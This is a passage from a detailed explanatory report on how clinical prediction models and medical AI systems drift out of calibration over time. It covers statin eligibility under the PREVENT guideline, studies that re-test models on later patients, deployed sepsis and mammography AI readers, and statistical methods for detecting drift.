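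PREVENT doesn't lower everyone's predicted risk by the same proportion, so some of the people in this group are different. The total fell by 3.5 million among men and rose by 0.6 million among women, and the share of Black adults in this group fell by more than the share of white adults. The new guideline also added 2.1 million people aged 76 to 79, for whom the old one had no threshold based on predicted risk.

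When Diao and colleagues also counted people for whom a statin is only an option, the total rose from 86.2 million to 107.0 million, mainly because of the new rule about 30-year risk. Many people in their forties and fifties have a low risk over the next ten years but a much higher one over thirty. Under the broader count, nearly 80% of adults in their fifties would qualify.

The American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* describes another estimate, which Ahmed Sayed, Eric Peterson and Ann Marie Navar published in August 2026. They found that nearly 25 million more adults would be eligible for statins, raising the eligible share from 26% to 41%. Diao and colleagues' percentages are higher, rising from 47.8% to 59.4%, because the two groups counted different people. Sayed and his colleagues included only adults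 who had no cardiovascular disease and were not yet taking a cholesterol-lowering drug. Diao and colleagues also counted current statin users, who add to the totals before and after the change but not to the increase. The increases of 20.8 million and nearly 25 million adults are therefore easier to compare than the percentages. Both analyses found that the 30-year rule was the largest cause of the increase.

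Whether a more accurate formula should lead to less treatment depends on how much benefit justifies taking a drug. Suppose a statin prevents a quarter of heart attacks and strokes. It then prevents two events among 100 people with a true ten-year risk of 8%, and one among 100 people with a true risk of 4%. If an outdated formula gives 8% when the true risk is 4%, doctors will think they are preventing two events per 100 patients when they are preventing one. After the correction, a guideline committee that requires two prevented events per 100 people should keep the treatment threshold at 8% and treat fewer patients. A committee that considers one enough should lower the threshold to 4%, so that the same patients get the drug as before, but with a more accurate estimate of its benefit.

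Keeping the old thresholds would also have had a downside. *Projected Changes in Statin and Antihypertensive Therapy Eligibility* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2024) estimated that using PREVENT with the earlier thresholds would make 15.8 million Americans ineligible for statins or blood pressure drugs. This could result in 107,000 additional heart attacks and strokes over ten years, or about one for every 150 people who lost eligibility. Some would treat all 150 to prevent that one, while others would not, because the other 149 would take a drug for ten years without avoiding a heart attack or stroke.

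England lowered its threshold for prescribing statins while its formula was still overestimating risk. In July 2014 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which issues guidance for the health service, reduced the threshold from a ten-year risk of 20% to 10%. The institute estimated that this made 4.5 million more people eligible, as reported in *Impact of lowering the risk threshold for statin treatment on statin prescribing*. In *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, Pate and others calculated that if the model had included the downward trend, 62% of the women and 51% of the men with a predicted risk of 10% or more in 2016 would have fallen below that threshold. Across England, this could affect almost 4 million people. The lower threshold may still have been a good choice, but many of the patients it covered were less likely to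 benefit than their doctors told them.

The 30-year predictions in the new American guideline will be much harder to check. Diao and colleagues note that they could not assess how accurate these predictions are for the people surveyed, because the survey data contain no 30-year outcomes. A prediction made for a 45-year-old in 2026 can't be fully checked until 2056. If the guideline works as intended, many people given these predictions will have taken statins for decades by then, and researchers who find fewer heart attacks than PREVENT predicted will again have to work out how much of the difference is due to treatment.

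## Machine-learning models re-tested on later patients

Researchers use old hospital records to test whether machine-learning models become outdated as EuroSCORE did. They train a model on a hospital's records from earlier years, leave it unchanged, and check how well it predicts what happened to later patients.

### Training on early years and testing on later ones

*Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time* (Zhou, Chen and Lipton, 2023) turns this procedure into a software package. The package trains a model only on records available by a given date. It tests the model on held-back patients from the last year of those records and on all patients from each later year, then repeats this with a later date. If the training records end in 2006, the results for 2010 show how a four-year-old model performs.

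Using eight datasets, Zhou and colleagues compared testing on later patients with the usual test, which uses a random sample of patients from all years. The AUC from the usual test was mostly higher than that of any model developers could have built at the time. Few researchers use the more realistic test, though. None of the 23 papers at a 2022 conference on machine learning in health care took time into account.

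Privacy protections can make it hard to re-test a model on later patients. MIMIC-III, a widely used public database of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital, shifts each patient's dates by a random amount to somewhere between 2100 and 2200, so users of the public data can't tell which patients came first. Nestor, McDermott and colleagues needed a special agreement to see the real years for their 2019 paper, *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*.

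No doctor saw the frozen models' predictions, so the predictions can't have influenced anyone's treatment or recorded diagnosis. This rules out the feedback loop that Adam and colleagues simulated. It also means researchers can count how many patients a model would have flagged, but not how many of those patients doctors would have treated, retested or sent home. Doctors might have dismissed most of the false alarms.

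The test also needs outcome data. In *Domain Shifts in Machine Learning Based Covid-19 Diagnosis From Blood Tests*, Roland, Böck and colleagues (2022) study models that diagnose COVID-19 from routine blood results, with a PCR test as the standard of comparison. Other researchers use laboratory criteria, records of deaths, or the diagnosis codes that hospitals assign at discharge.

### Kidney injury among American veterans

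The closest parallel to the EuroSCORE results comes from US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) used admissions from 2003 to build seven models that predict whether a patient will suffer a sudden loss of kidney function in hospital. Some were regressions and others were machine-learning models, including a neural network and a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The researchers then tested all seven on patients from each of the next nine years.

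All the models kept their discrimination but overpredicted. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* reports an AUC of roughly 0.75 throughout and a steady fall in the share of patients with kidney injury, from 7.7% to 6.2%. If a model had kept predicting an average of 7.7%, its observed-to-expected ratio would have been 0.81 by the end. The actual average prediction could have been higher than 7.7%, because the later patients were older and more of them had diabetes or a history of cancer.

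Overprediction grew over the years in the regression models but stayed small and stable in the random forest and the neural network. Davis and colleagues linked the general overprediction to the falling rate of kidney injury, a prevalence shift. The differences between the models coincided with changes in how strongly the inputs were associated with the outcome. These changes amounted to some concept shift, which affected the machine-learning models less than the regressions.

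The rate of kidney injury took nine years to fall by a fifth, whereas children's asthma visits near the Shenango plant fell by about two-fifths within a month. Davis and colleagues recommend that hospitals update their models in response to periods of rapid drift instead of only once or twice a year. A hospital that waited for its annual review after a plant closure could spend most of a year with predictions that are much too high.

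It is too early to conclude that machine-learning models drift less than regressions. *Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality* (Davis, Lasko and colleagues, 2018) repeated the exercise with models that predict death within 30 days, starting from admissions in 2006. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017), a thesis that covers both outcomes, reports that one of the mortality regressions drifted about as little as the random forest. That regression included a penalty on large weights, which limits how heavily a model relies on any one input. How developers fit a regression may therefore matter as much as whether they choose a regression or a more complex model.

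The review *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* describes a study of hospital readmissions by Iwagami and colleagues in which deep neural networks underestimated the risk of the patients most likely to be readmitted, the opposite of the error that leads to overdiagnosis. The study also measured the calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are spread out correctly and below 1 when high predictions are too high and low predictions too low. On later patients, the slope was about 1 for logistic regression and 0.88 to 0.93 for random forests and another tree-based method. A slope below 1 can also come from overfitting, in which case the model had the fault from the start.

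### More false alarms at one hospital but not another

*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models (2024)* is unusual because it counts false alarms as well as measuring discrimination. It covers kidney injury, delirium (sudden confusion) and sepsis at two German hospitals. Hospital M is a community hospital, and Hospital H specializes in heart disease and diabetes. The researchers trained a separate model for each condition at each hospital, using records from 2009 to 2017 at Hospital M and from 2017 and 2018 at Hospital H. They tested the models on all later patients up to 2021.

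| | Patients with the condition, first and last test year | Patients flagged, first and last test year | AUC, first and last test year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital M (2018 and 2021) | | | |
| Kidney injury | 14.6%, 17.6% | 22.4%, 26.6% | 0.905, 0.907 |
| Delirium | 2.2%, 2.6% | 10.8%, 15.4% | 0.976, 0.962 |
| Sepsis | 1.7%, 1.7% | 11.9%, 17.2% | 0.963, 0.956 |
| Hospital H (2019 and 2021) | | | |
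| Kidney injury | 25.2%, 25.6% | 32.7%, 32.8% | 0.908, 0.914 |
| Delirium | 3.3%, 2.9% | 20.6%, 20.5% | 0.947, 0.936 |
| Sepsis | 3.7%, 3.9% | 12.8%, 12.8% | 0.974, 0.984 |

None of the changes in AUC was statistically significant. But at Hospital M, the sepsis model flagged 1,186 of every 10,000 patients in 2018 and 1,717 in 2021, while the number who had sepsis stayed at about 167. Even if the model caught every case, 1,019 of its flags were wrong in 2018 and 1,550 in 2021.

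The study reports this as a rise in "overdiagnosis", a word it uses loosely to mean the false positive rate. The rise wasn't caused by a disease becoming rarer. The researchers think it probably happened because patients' records at Hospital M came to contain more observations. The system recalculates a patient's risk throughout the stay and raises an alert whenever the risk reaches the threshold, so more data could give it more chances to raise a false alarm. This can't be the whole explanation, because records at Hospital H also grew and false alarms there didn't become more common.

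Whether the additional alarms matter depends on how the hospital weighs them against missed cases. The researchers calculated each model's net benefit, which is the number of correct flags minus a weighted number of false ones, where the weight is the odds at the chosen risk threshold. Hospital M's threshold for sepsis was a risk of 2.67%, so one correct flag counts as much as about 36 false ones, and 530 additional false alarms among 10,000 patients are only as bad as about 15 more missed cases. The study found no significant loss of net benefit in any year.

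That result holds only if nurses and doctors keep responding to alerts as they did at first. The researchers acknowledge that too many unnecessary alerts can make staff less responsive, and a test on old records can't show whether this would have happened. Several of the researchers worked for Dedalus HealthCare, a company that supplies hospital software, and commercial restrictions prevent others from checking the data and code.

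The models' predicted risks were all too high at first because the developers had kept only five patients without a condition in the training data for each patient who had it. This made every condition look as if it affected one patient in six. The developers corrected the predicted risks before testing the models on later years. In those years, the kidney models stayed calibrated at both hospitals, but calibration shifted for delirium and sepsis at Hospital M and slightly for sepsis at Hospital H.

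Kidney injury was the most common of the three conditions, so the researchers checked whether its larger numbers had hidden a similar problem. They reduced the number of patients, and separately reduced the share with kidney injury to match that of delirium. Neither change produced a shift. They still suspect the outcome data. They identified kidney injury by fixed criteria that use laboratory values, and delirium and sepsis by discharge codes. If doctors started to code sepsis differently, an unchanged model would appear to drift.

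The recorded rate of delirium at Hospital H rose sharply while staff were making extensive efforts to recognize the condition. The researchers discarded all data from before 2017 because they suspected that earlier cases had gone unrecorded. A model trained on the earlier data would have learned too low a rate and would probably have predicted too few cases later. When recognition of a disease improves, a model trained on old data can therefore underpredict it, which is the opposite of the error that a plant closure can cause.

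### Stable models and changed record systems

Some of the models that Zhou and colleagues tested had a fairly stable AUC over time. One was a neural network that looked for 14 findings, such as pneumonia and fractures, in 376,204 chest X-rays taken from about 2010 to 2018. Others predicted death among 53,050 intensive-care patients from about 2009 to 2020, and among 143,709 people waiting for a liver transplant from 2005 to 2017. The researchers suggest that the diseases and outcomes may have changed little. For the X-rays and the intensive-care patients, they knew the date of each record only to within a three-year range, which could have smoothed out brief declines.

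These results are evidence against the idea that every medical model decays. They provide less evidence about overprediction, because Zhou and colleagues measured how well the models ranked patients, not whether the predicted risks were right. The kidney models for veterans would have passed the same test. The X-ray model diagnoses conditions from their effects, so, like Model A, it could have kept its AUC even if pneumonia had become half as common.

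Other models in the same study did lose their ability to rank patients, most likely because of changes in how the data were coded. Zhou and colleagues trained models on American cancer registries to predict whether patients would be alive five years after diagnosis. For lung cancer, the AUC jumped in 1988, when the registries introduced new codes for how far a tumour had spread, and dropped around 2003, when they withdrew those codes. Models trained only on the most recent four years did worst, because they depended on the codes. Models trained on all the earlier records avoided the drop, because those records included patients without the codes.

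Performance fell even more at the Boston hospital, which replaced its record system in 2008. Nestor and colleagues used the first 24 hours of data from 21,877 intensive-care stays to predict whether the patient would die there and whether the stay would exceed three days. The new system gave every measurement a new code. Heart rate, for example, changed from 211 to 220045, so a model trained on the old codes no longer received any data under 211. The AUC of a random forest fell by 0.29 for predicting death, which is most of the difference between an excellent model and chance, and by 0.10 for predicting a long stay.

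Retraining every year on all the earlier records didn't prevent the drop in performance, because the first patients in the new system had codes that hardly appeared in the old data. Most of the models were slow to recover, and one type of neural network began to improve only after about two years. A simpler method, which worked much better, was to have experts sort the 181 measurements into 68 clinical groups, so that both codes for heart rate fed the same input. The AUC then fell by only 0.06 for predicting deaths and 0.03 for predicting long stays. Automatic methods of combining the measurements were less successful.

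The patients and their diseases didn't have to change for these models to fail. The finding also isn't evidence of overdiagnosis, because a lower AUC doesn't show whether the models predicted too many deaths or too few. *Validation is not enough* follows systems after installation and likewise links worsening calibration more strongly to missing or delayed inputs than to changes in prevalence. A hospital whose model deteriorates should therefore check its data feeds before concluding that the disease has become rarer.

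The two kinds of change require different training data. In most of their datasets, Zhou and colleagues got better results by training on all the available history than on only the latest four periods. The exception was a national dataset of 941,140 patients hospitalized with COVID-19, where models trained on the latest four months consistently did better. They suggest that recent data are preferable when conditions change quickly and there are many patients. A plant closure changes conditions quickly, but a town clinic may have too few recent patients to train a model on.

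More complex models didn't reliably last longer either. For lung cancer, a neural network and a tree-based method beat logistic regression only during the first four years after training. In the national COVID-19 data, their advantage disappeared after seven months. Davis and colleagues found the opposite for calibration, so a developer can't choose a long-lasting model by its type alone.

### A dengue model used at different prevalences

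Most of the models above predict events during or after a hospital stay. *Assessing generalizability of a dengue classifier across multiple datasets* (Lu, Li and Evans, 2025) examines a model that diagnoses a disease the patient already has, which is closer to the case of the polluted town. Dengue is a viral infection spread by mosquitoes. Its early symptoms resemble those of several other infections, and good laboratory tests aren't available everywhere. The model is a logistic regression that uses age, white blood cell count and platelet count.

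The researchers trained it separately on patients from five countries and tried each version on the others.

| Patients | Number | Ages | Share with dengue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam, 2010–2012 | 5,726 | 1 to 15 | 29.7% |
| Indonesia, 2013–2016 | 1,486 | 1 to 98 | 31.4% |
| Philippines, 2015–2019 | 1,573 | 1 to 85 | 16.3% |
| Thailand | 257 | 6 months to 15 years | 60.7% |
| Malaysia, 2018 | 368 | Adults | 45.4% |

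The groups come from different places, so the test doesn't show how one model performs as it ages. Prevalence, patients' ages and the reasons for enrolling them all differ at once, which probably makes the test harder than a change over time in one town would be. The test is useful because the true diagnoses are available for every group and prevalence differs widely between them.

Age differences caused the most obvious failures. When the researchers trained the model on Thai children and tested it on Indonesian patients of all ages, the AUC was as low as 0.55, barely better than chance. The AUC rose when they limited the test to patients in the training data's age range. Adding inputs didn't solve the problem. One version with 11 inputs, trained on Vietnamese children, ranked patients in the Philippines and Malaysia worse than chance, while the version with three inputs did not.

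The predicted risks were often wrong even where the models ranked patients well. They tended to be too high when prevalence was lower in the new group than in the group used for training, and too low when it was higher. If prevalence were the only difference between Thailand and the Philippines, a Filipino patient given a 60% risk by the Thai model would have a risk of about 16%, and a Thai patient given 16% by the Philippine model would have a risk of about 60%. A difference in prevalence can therefore cause overdiagnosis when a model is moved in one direction and missed cases when it is moved in the other.

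Thresholds didn't transfer well either. The threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity was a risk of 21% in the Philippines and about 60% in Thailand. With a threshold from another country, the model often had high sensitivity and low specificity, or the reverse.

Lu and colleagues then used Bayes' rule to correct the predictions for prevalence, based on the true share of patients with dengue in each test group. The Thai researchers had measured blood counts twice, so there were six versions of the data and 28 pairs to compare. The correction brought the predicted risks closer to the actual diagnoses in 20 pairs, which is good support for a method that needs just one new number. But it didn't help in the other eight, and a clinic without diagnoses of its own couldn't tell whether the correction had helped.

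A likely reason for the failures is that the patients without dengue differed between the two studies. The Vietnamese study enrolled children with suspected dengue who had been ill for less than three days. The Philippine study enrolled people of all ages with a suspected bloodstream infection and a fever lasting up to three weeks. The correction assumes that people without dengue are alike in both groups, but patients with such different illnesses may well have different blood counts.

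The results were much worse when the researchers estimated the prevalence from the model's outputs instead of using the known value. The alert-rate method of Lipton and colleagues gave a median estimate about 28% too high, and several of its estimates were below zero or above 100%. The repeated averaging method of Saerens and colleagues gave a median about 20% too high. The researchers were surprised that simply averaging the uncorrected risks gave a median error of less than 2%.

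That last figure is less encouraging than it looks, because the study included nearly every pair in both directions and the errors would largely cancel in the median. Uncorrected risks are usually biased towards the prevalence in the training data, so their simple average is too high when a model moves from Thailand to the Philippines and too low when it moves back. After a plant closes, the model moves in only one direction, from higher prevalence to lower, so the simple average would tend to be too high, as it was for Model A. None of the three methods was consistently reliable, and all did particularly badly on the Thai and Malaysian patients.

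## Deployed systems observed in hospitals

Unlike a frozen model that researchers test on old records, a model in daily use sends alerts to nurses and doctors, who have to deal with the false alarms. They may notice a fault long before anyone compares the predictions with outcomes, but whether they do depends heavily on the kind of fault.

### Sepsis alerts at the start of the pandemic

Many American hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns staff when a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted its alerts in four health systems from November 2019 to April 2020, with at most one alert per patient per day. They aligned each hospital's counts by the date of its first COVID-19 case.

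| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The share of patients with an alert more than doubled, partly because the hospitals had fewer patients. One week after the first case, the share was already rising although the number of alerts had fallen slightly. If the number of alerts had stayed at 953 a day, the share would still have reached 14% by the third week. The hospitals had cancelled elective operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. The total number of alerts also rose by 43%, so staff had more work even with a third fewer patients.

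These counts don't show how many alerts were wrong, and Wong and colleagues did not evaluate the model's accuracy. More than a quarter of hospital patients in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died, so many of the alerts may have been for people in real danger.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* compares a sepsis model's alerts with what happened in 31,951 hospital stays. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of them, and there were six false alerts for every true one. The reported sensitivity of 62% and specificity of 87.6% imply that the model flagged about 14% of stays. Suppose that share then rose to 21%. If the only cause was more sepsis, about 17% of patients would have it and half of the alerts would be right. If sepsis was no more common and the model had started to flag more patients without it, only one alert in ten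 would be right. A hospital would need outcome data to tell these two cases apart, because the alert rate would be 21% in both.

At the University of Michigan, nurses reported too many alerts, and the hospital switched the model off between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson and colleagues describe the alerts as spurious and attribute them to dataset shift. Wong and colleagues, writing four months later, say only that dataset shift could have been the cause. Karandeep Singh of the University of Michigan co-wrote both papers. The later wording is safer because neither paper reports how many of Michigan's alerts were wrong.

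The hospital could still have had good reason to switch the model off. Wong and colleagues point out that many hospitals' sepsis procedures are designed for bacterial infections, so even a correct alert might have led to unsuitable care for a patient with COVID-19.

### A software upgrade in Aberdeen

In British breast screening, two people read every mammogram, and women whose images look suspicious return for more tests. A reader's recall rate is the share of women that reader would call back, which is equivalent to an alert rate.

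Researchers in Aberdeen ran a commercial AI reader called Mia on 55,916 mammograms that the local screening service had taken between 2016 and 2019. The AI read them years later, so it had no effect on anyone's care. At the manufacturer's standard threshold it would have recalled 47.7% of the women, whereas the service had recalled 5.0%. Nobody had evaluated Mia on the service's model of X-ray machine before.

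After the manufacturer worked out a new threshold for the site, a second problem became visible. The AI's recall rate had jumped on four of the five X-ray machines, on dates that differed between machines. The researchers found from the information stored with each image that the jumps coincided with upgrades to the machines' software. The AI's monthly recall rate was between 8.3% and 13.2% before the upgrades and between 23.8% and 38.6% afterwards, while the first human reader's rate showed no such jump. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) reports that the upgrade had changed the sharpness of the images in a way that people could hardly see.

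A rise in breast cancer can't explain the jumps, because each machine's jump came on the day of its upgrade. But anyone who had only the overall recall rate and assumed that prevalence had changed could have badly overestimated it. With the sensitivity and specificity that Mia eventually reached in Aberdeen, the formula for estimating prevalence from the alert rate would give a cancer prevalence of 22% for a recall rate of 30%, whereas screening had found cancer in 0.8% of the women.

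The manufacturer corrected the fault by setting one threshold for images from the old software and a higher one for images from the new. Mia's recall rate fell to 13.0%, still more than twice that of the first human reader. Mia would have detected 277 of the 303 cancers that screening had found, compared with the first reader's 261. The researchers had noticed the fault without looking at any outcomes, but to correct it the manufacturer needed 16,204 mammograms with known results, including those of 200 women with confirmed cancer. Few of these cancers dated from after the upgrade, so the researchers had to supply 35 more.

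The Aberdeen service then used a newer version of Mia on current patients. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (De Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes its use on 10,889 women in 2023. Because of the earlier finding, the service made no changes to its X-ray machines during the study. The manufacturer recommended recalibrating the AI first, but there was no time and the approvals were too difficult, so the service kept thresholds from the old data. The recall rate was 14.6% instead of 13.0%. De Vries and colleagues think the difference could be natural variation or the result of another software change before the study began.

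In the same study, Mia flagged 1,345 women whom the human readers had not recalled. Specialists reviewed their images and dismissed 1,290 of the flags, mostly in under 30 seconds. They recalled the other 55 women, and 11 had cancer. A model that flags too many people therefore takes up readers' time before it affects patients, as long as someone reviews its flags independently. Four of the 11 cancers had not yet invaded the surrounding tissue, and the study can't show whether these would ever have caused harm.

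### Eight-year-old thresholds in London

Google's AI reader is a clearer example of outdated data. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of it at 12 screening sites in London between November 2023 and February 2024. The AI read new mammograms as they came in, but its results did not affect anyone's care. The researchers had used images from about 2016 to set a threshold for each of the two screening services involved.

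Within two weeks it was clear that the AI was recalling far too many women. The researchers raised both thresholds and continued.

| | AI, old threshold | First human reader, same period | AI, new threshold | First human reader, same period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The AI's recall rate was meant to be no more than 2 percentage points above the first reader's. The change achieved this at the first service, but at the second the AI's rate was still 5.3 points higher. The AUC was 0.98, the same as on the old images, so the AI ranked women as well as before. Like EuroSCORE, it put too many people above the threshold.

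Kelly and colleagues relied on the recall rate because outcomes were not yet available. Even complete screening results would have been of little use so early. They collected 3,678 mammograms before changing the thresholds. Screening found cancer in about 0.8% of the women in the whole study, so this first batch would have included only about 30 such cases. Cancers that screening misses can take three years to appear.

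They also had a comparison that many clinics lack, because a person read every mammogram independently of the AI. If breast cancer had become rarer, the recall rates of both the AI and the human readers should have fallen. A large gap between the two rates suggested that the problem was the AI or its threshold. The comparison is imperfect because human readers change too. Kelly and colleagues found that readers at the second service had become less likely to recall healthy women since 2016, which would make an unchanged AI look worse.

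They list this change in the readers as one source of drift over the eight years, along with differences in the women screened and newer X-ray machines. In the old data, the AI already recalled 10.9% of women X-rayed on a newer machine and 6.3% of those X-rayed on an older one. None of these causes involves breast cancer becoming less common. The London case therefore shows that old data can make a diagnostic system recall too many people, but it doesn't show that an outdated disease rate caused the problem.

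Such changes to equipment are common. Mackenzie and colleagues collected settings from 498 British mammography machines in 2023 and early 2024 and found two to seven software versions in use for each model. They also explain that an AI's training images are always a few years old because, ideally, a mammogram counts as normal only if the woman's next screening is also clear, and in Britain that screening comes three years later.

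### A new blood test kit in Israel

Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health-care organization, uses a model to decide which chronically ill patients nurses should contact first. The model uses 48 inputs to predict each patient's risk of being admitted to hospital in the next year. Clalit trained it in 2020 on data from 2018. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) describes what happened when Clalit's laboratories changed a test.

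A new kit for measuring lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme that damaged tissue releases into the blood, came into use in March 2023. In mid-2023, Clalit's automatic monitoring of the model's inputs detected a shift in the LDH values, which staff traced to the kit. The values continued to diverge from the old ones for 18 months. A likely reason is that the model uses each patient's most recent result, so the new kit affected a patient's prediction only after their next blood test.

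Clalit then ran the model on past records with and without a correction for the new kit. By 18 months, leaving the values uncorrected would have shifted the predicted risk by more than 0.1 percentage points for nearly 10% of patients, and by more than one point for about 1%. Noori and colleagues argue that even small shifts could lead to clinically important errors. A change from 10% to 10.1% seems unlikely to do so, though a full point could move a patient up or down the nurses' list. Noori and colleagues add that the effect would have been larger if the model had relied more heavily on LDH.

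The simulation compared two sets of predictions with each other, not with later hospital admissions. Noori and colleagues don't report whether the predicted risks went up or down, so the case isn't evidence of overprediction. It does show the advantage of monitoring inputs, because Clalit found the change within months. If it had relied on outcomes, it would have had to wait until spring 2024 for the full results of predictions made when the new kit arrived.

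### Faults that nobody notices

These four cases came to light in different ways.

| | Speed of the change | Effect on the alert rate | How people noticed | What outcomes could add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alerts in US hospitals | A few weeks | More than doubled | Nurses complained, at Michigan | Whether the alerts were wrong |
| Mammograms in Aberdeen | Immediate on each machine | Roughly tripled | Recall rates jumped on different dates | New thresholds |
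| Mammograms in London | Built up over eight years | Two to three times the human rate from the first weeks | Researchers compared the AI with human readers | Whether the AI still ranked women correctly |
| LDH values at Clalit | Gradual over 18 months | None reported | Automatic monitoring of inputs | Whether the predictions had become worse |

The change in London was gradual, but the researchers saw all of it at once because they started using 2016 thresholds in 2023. If the AI had been running since 2016, its recall rate might have risen slightly each year as the service replaced its machines, and staff could have got used to it.

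In the sepsis and mammography cases, people noticed too many alerts, but a model like Model A produces fewer alerts when a disease becomes rarer. If the disease had been as common as kidney injury in the American veterans' hospitals, and had declined as slowly, the share of patients Model A flagged would have fallen from 16.2% to 15.0% over nine years, while the share of flags that were wrong rose from 57% to 63%. Nurses are unlikely to complain about slightly fewer alerts. Model B would give as many alerts as before, and a monitoring system like Clalit's would detect nothing unusual in its inputs.

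BEACON, a model that warns of failing circulation or breathing in an intensive-care unit in Bern, had two faults, and doctors noticed only one. They complained that it raised too many alarms just after patients arrived. Noori and colleagues analysed a complete log of its predictions for 212 admissions and confirmed that 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour. The hospital stopped sending those alarms to doctors.

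The log also showed a fault in the model that doctors could not see at the bedside. Among patients whose circulation was about to fail, the average predicted risk fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as their last blood test for lactate (a sign of poor circulation) got older. The model had partly learned that doctors order this test when they are worried, so it predicted a lower risk for patients without a recent test. The falling risk could easily have reassured a doctor. The researchers found the error because they knew which patients had deteriorated within the next eight hours.

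Outcome data also showed that a model in New York consistently overpredicted missed appointments. Noori and colleagues examined 2.9 million of its predictions from May to December 2025. For nearly all appointments, the average predicted risk was 5 to 13 percentage points too high, depending on the time of day. About 19% of patients missed their appointments on ordinary days, so an error of 10 points means predicting roughly three missed appointments for every two that happen. This error is easy to measure because clinics record who turns up. The analysis doesn't establish whether the model's training data were out of date.

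Published failures are probably a biased sample, because somebody has to notice a fault, investigate it and find the cause before anyone can write about it. Staff notice a sudden rise in alerts within weeks, but they have no reason to look for slow overprediction when the alert rate is steady. Finlayson and colleagues call the Michigan case extreme and say that many causes of dataset shift are more subtle. No study seems to have measured this bias. Slow overprediction does get reported when good outcome data exist, as with EuroSCORE and the kidney models. There are few such reports about diagnostic systems in daily use, which could mean that the problem is rare or that few hospitals can detect it.

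More records won't necessarily settle the question, because hospitals may keep detailed logs only of predictions that look risky or unusual to save storage. Noori and colleagues warn that this practice favours problems people already recognize and can leave out the ordinary, low-risk cases that might reveal a slow failure.

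## Experiments on detecting and correcting the error

A hospital rarely knows when one of its models started to go wrong, so it can't easily judge whether its monitoring worked. Some researchers get around this by changing old records in a known way, such as removing half of the ill patients, then testing whether a detector raises an alarm and whether a repair makes the model accurate again. Others use a historical change with a known date, such as the arrival of COVID-19.

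A single alarm could be due to chance, so researchers who create the shift repeat the test on many random samples. They count how often the detector raises an alarm with and without a shift. Most detectors are designed to raise false alarms on about 5% of the unchanged samples.

### Three kinds of detector

One kind compares the inputs of current patients with those of earlier ones. An X-ray has too many pixels to compare directly, so another neural network, called an encoder, first condenses each image into a short list of numbers. A common measure of the difference between the two groups is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

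MMD² = average similarity within the old group + average similarity within the new group − 2 × average similarity between the groups

If the groups are alike, an image resembles those in the other group as much as those in its own, and the MMD is close to zero. To find out whether a larger value could be due to chance, the computer mixes all the images, splits them at random into two groups, and recalculates the MMD, repeating this hundreds of times. It flags a difference if fewer than 5% of the random splits give a value at least as large as the original.

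Another kind compares the model's predicted risks for earlier and current patients. At each risk level, it calculates the share of each group with a lower predicted risk, then finds the largest gap between the two shares. If 70% of earlier patients and 80% of current ones had a predicted risk under 10%, the gap at that level would be 10 percentage points. Comparing alert rates is the simplest version of this method.

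The third kind tracks calibration and needs data on patients' outcomes. *Detection of Calibration Drift in Clinical Prediction Models to Inform Model Updating* (Davis, Greevy and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that maintains a calibration curve, which gives the observed frequency of the outcome at each level of predicted risk, and adjusts it slightly as each new outcome arrives. The system looks for growing errors in an adaptive sliding window of recent patients. Such windows usually grow while the errors are steady and drop older patients when newer ones start to differ. According to Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2020), where Davis and colleagues work, the system alerts the hospital's technical staff if calibration gets worse.

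The invented models from the polluted town show what each detector would find after the plant closed.

| | Inputs | Outputs | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (signs of disease) | Fewer children have the signs | Alert rate falls from 26% to 19.6% | Observed-to-expected ratio falls from 1 to 0.76 |
| Model B (home address) | No change | No change | Observed-to-expected ratio falls from 1 to 0.63 |

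Predictions for about 350 children would be enough to detect the fall in Model A's alert rate four times out of five. For Model B, no number of children would be enough. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) defines input monitoring as a test of the hypothesis that P(X) has stayed the same. That hypothesis is true in Model B's town, so even a detector that works perfectly would raise only its usual false alarms.

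*Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives a similar example, in which a model trained to predict COVID-19 deaths before vaccination would dangerously overestimate them afterwards. An input detector would catch this only if vaccinated patients' scans looked different. In each of the following experiments, it therefore matters whether the change affected the inputs.

### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

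In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. Their model looked for 14 findings. To detect the arrival of COVID-19, they compared 500 images from one period of at least 30 days with 500 from an earlier one, then moved both periods forward and repeated the test.

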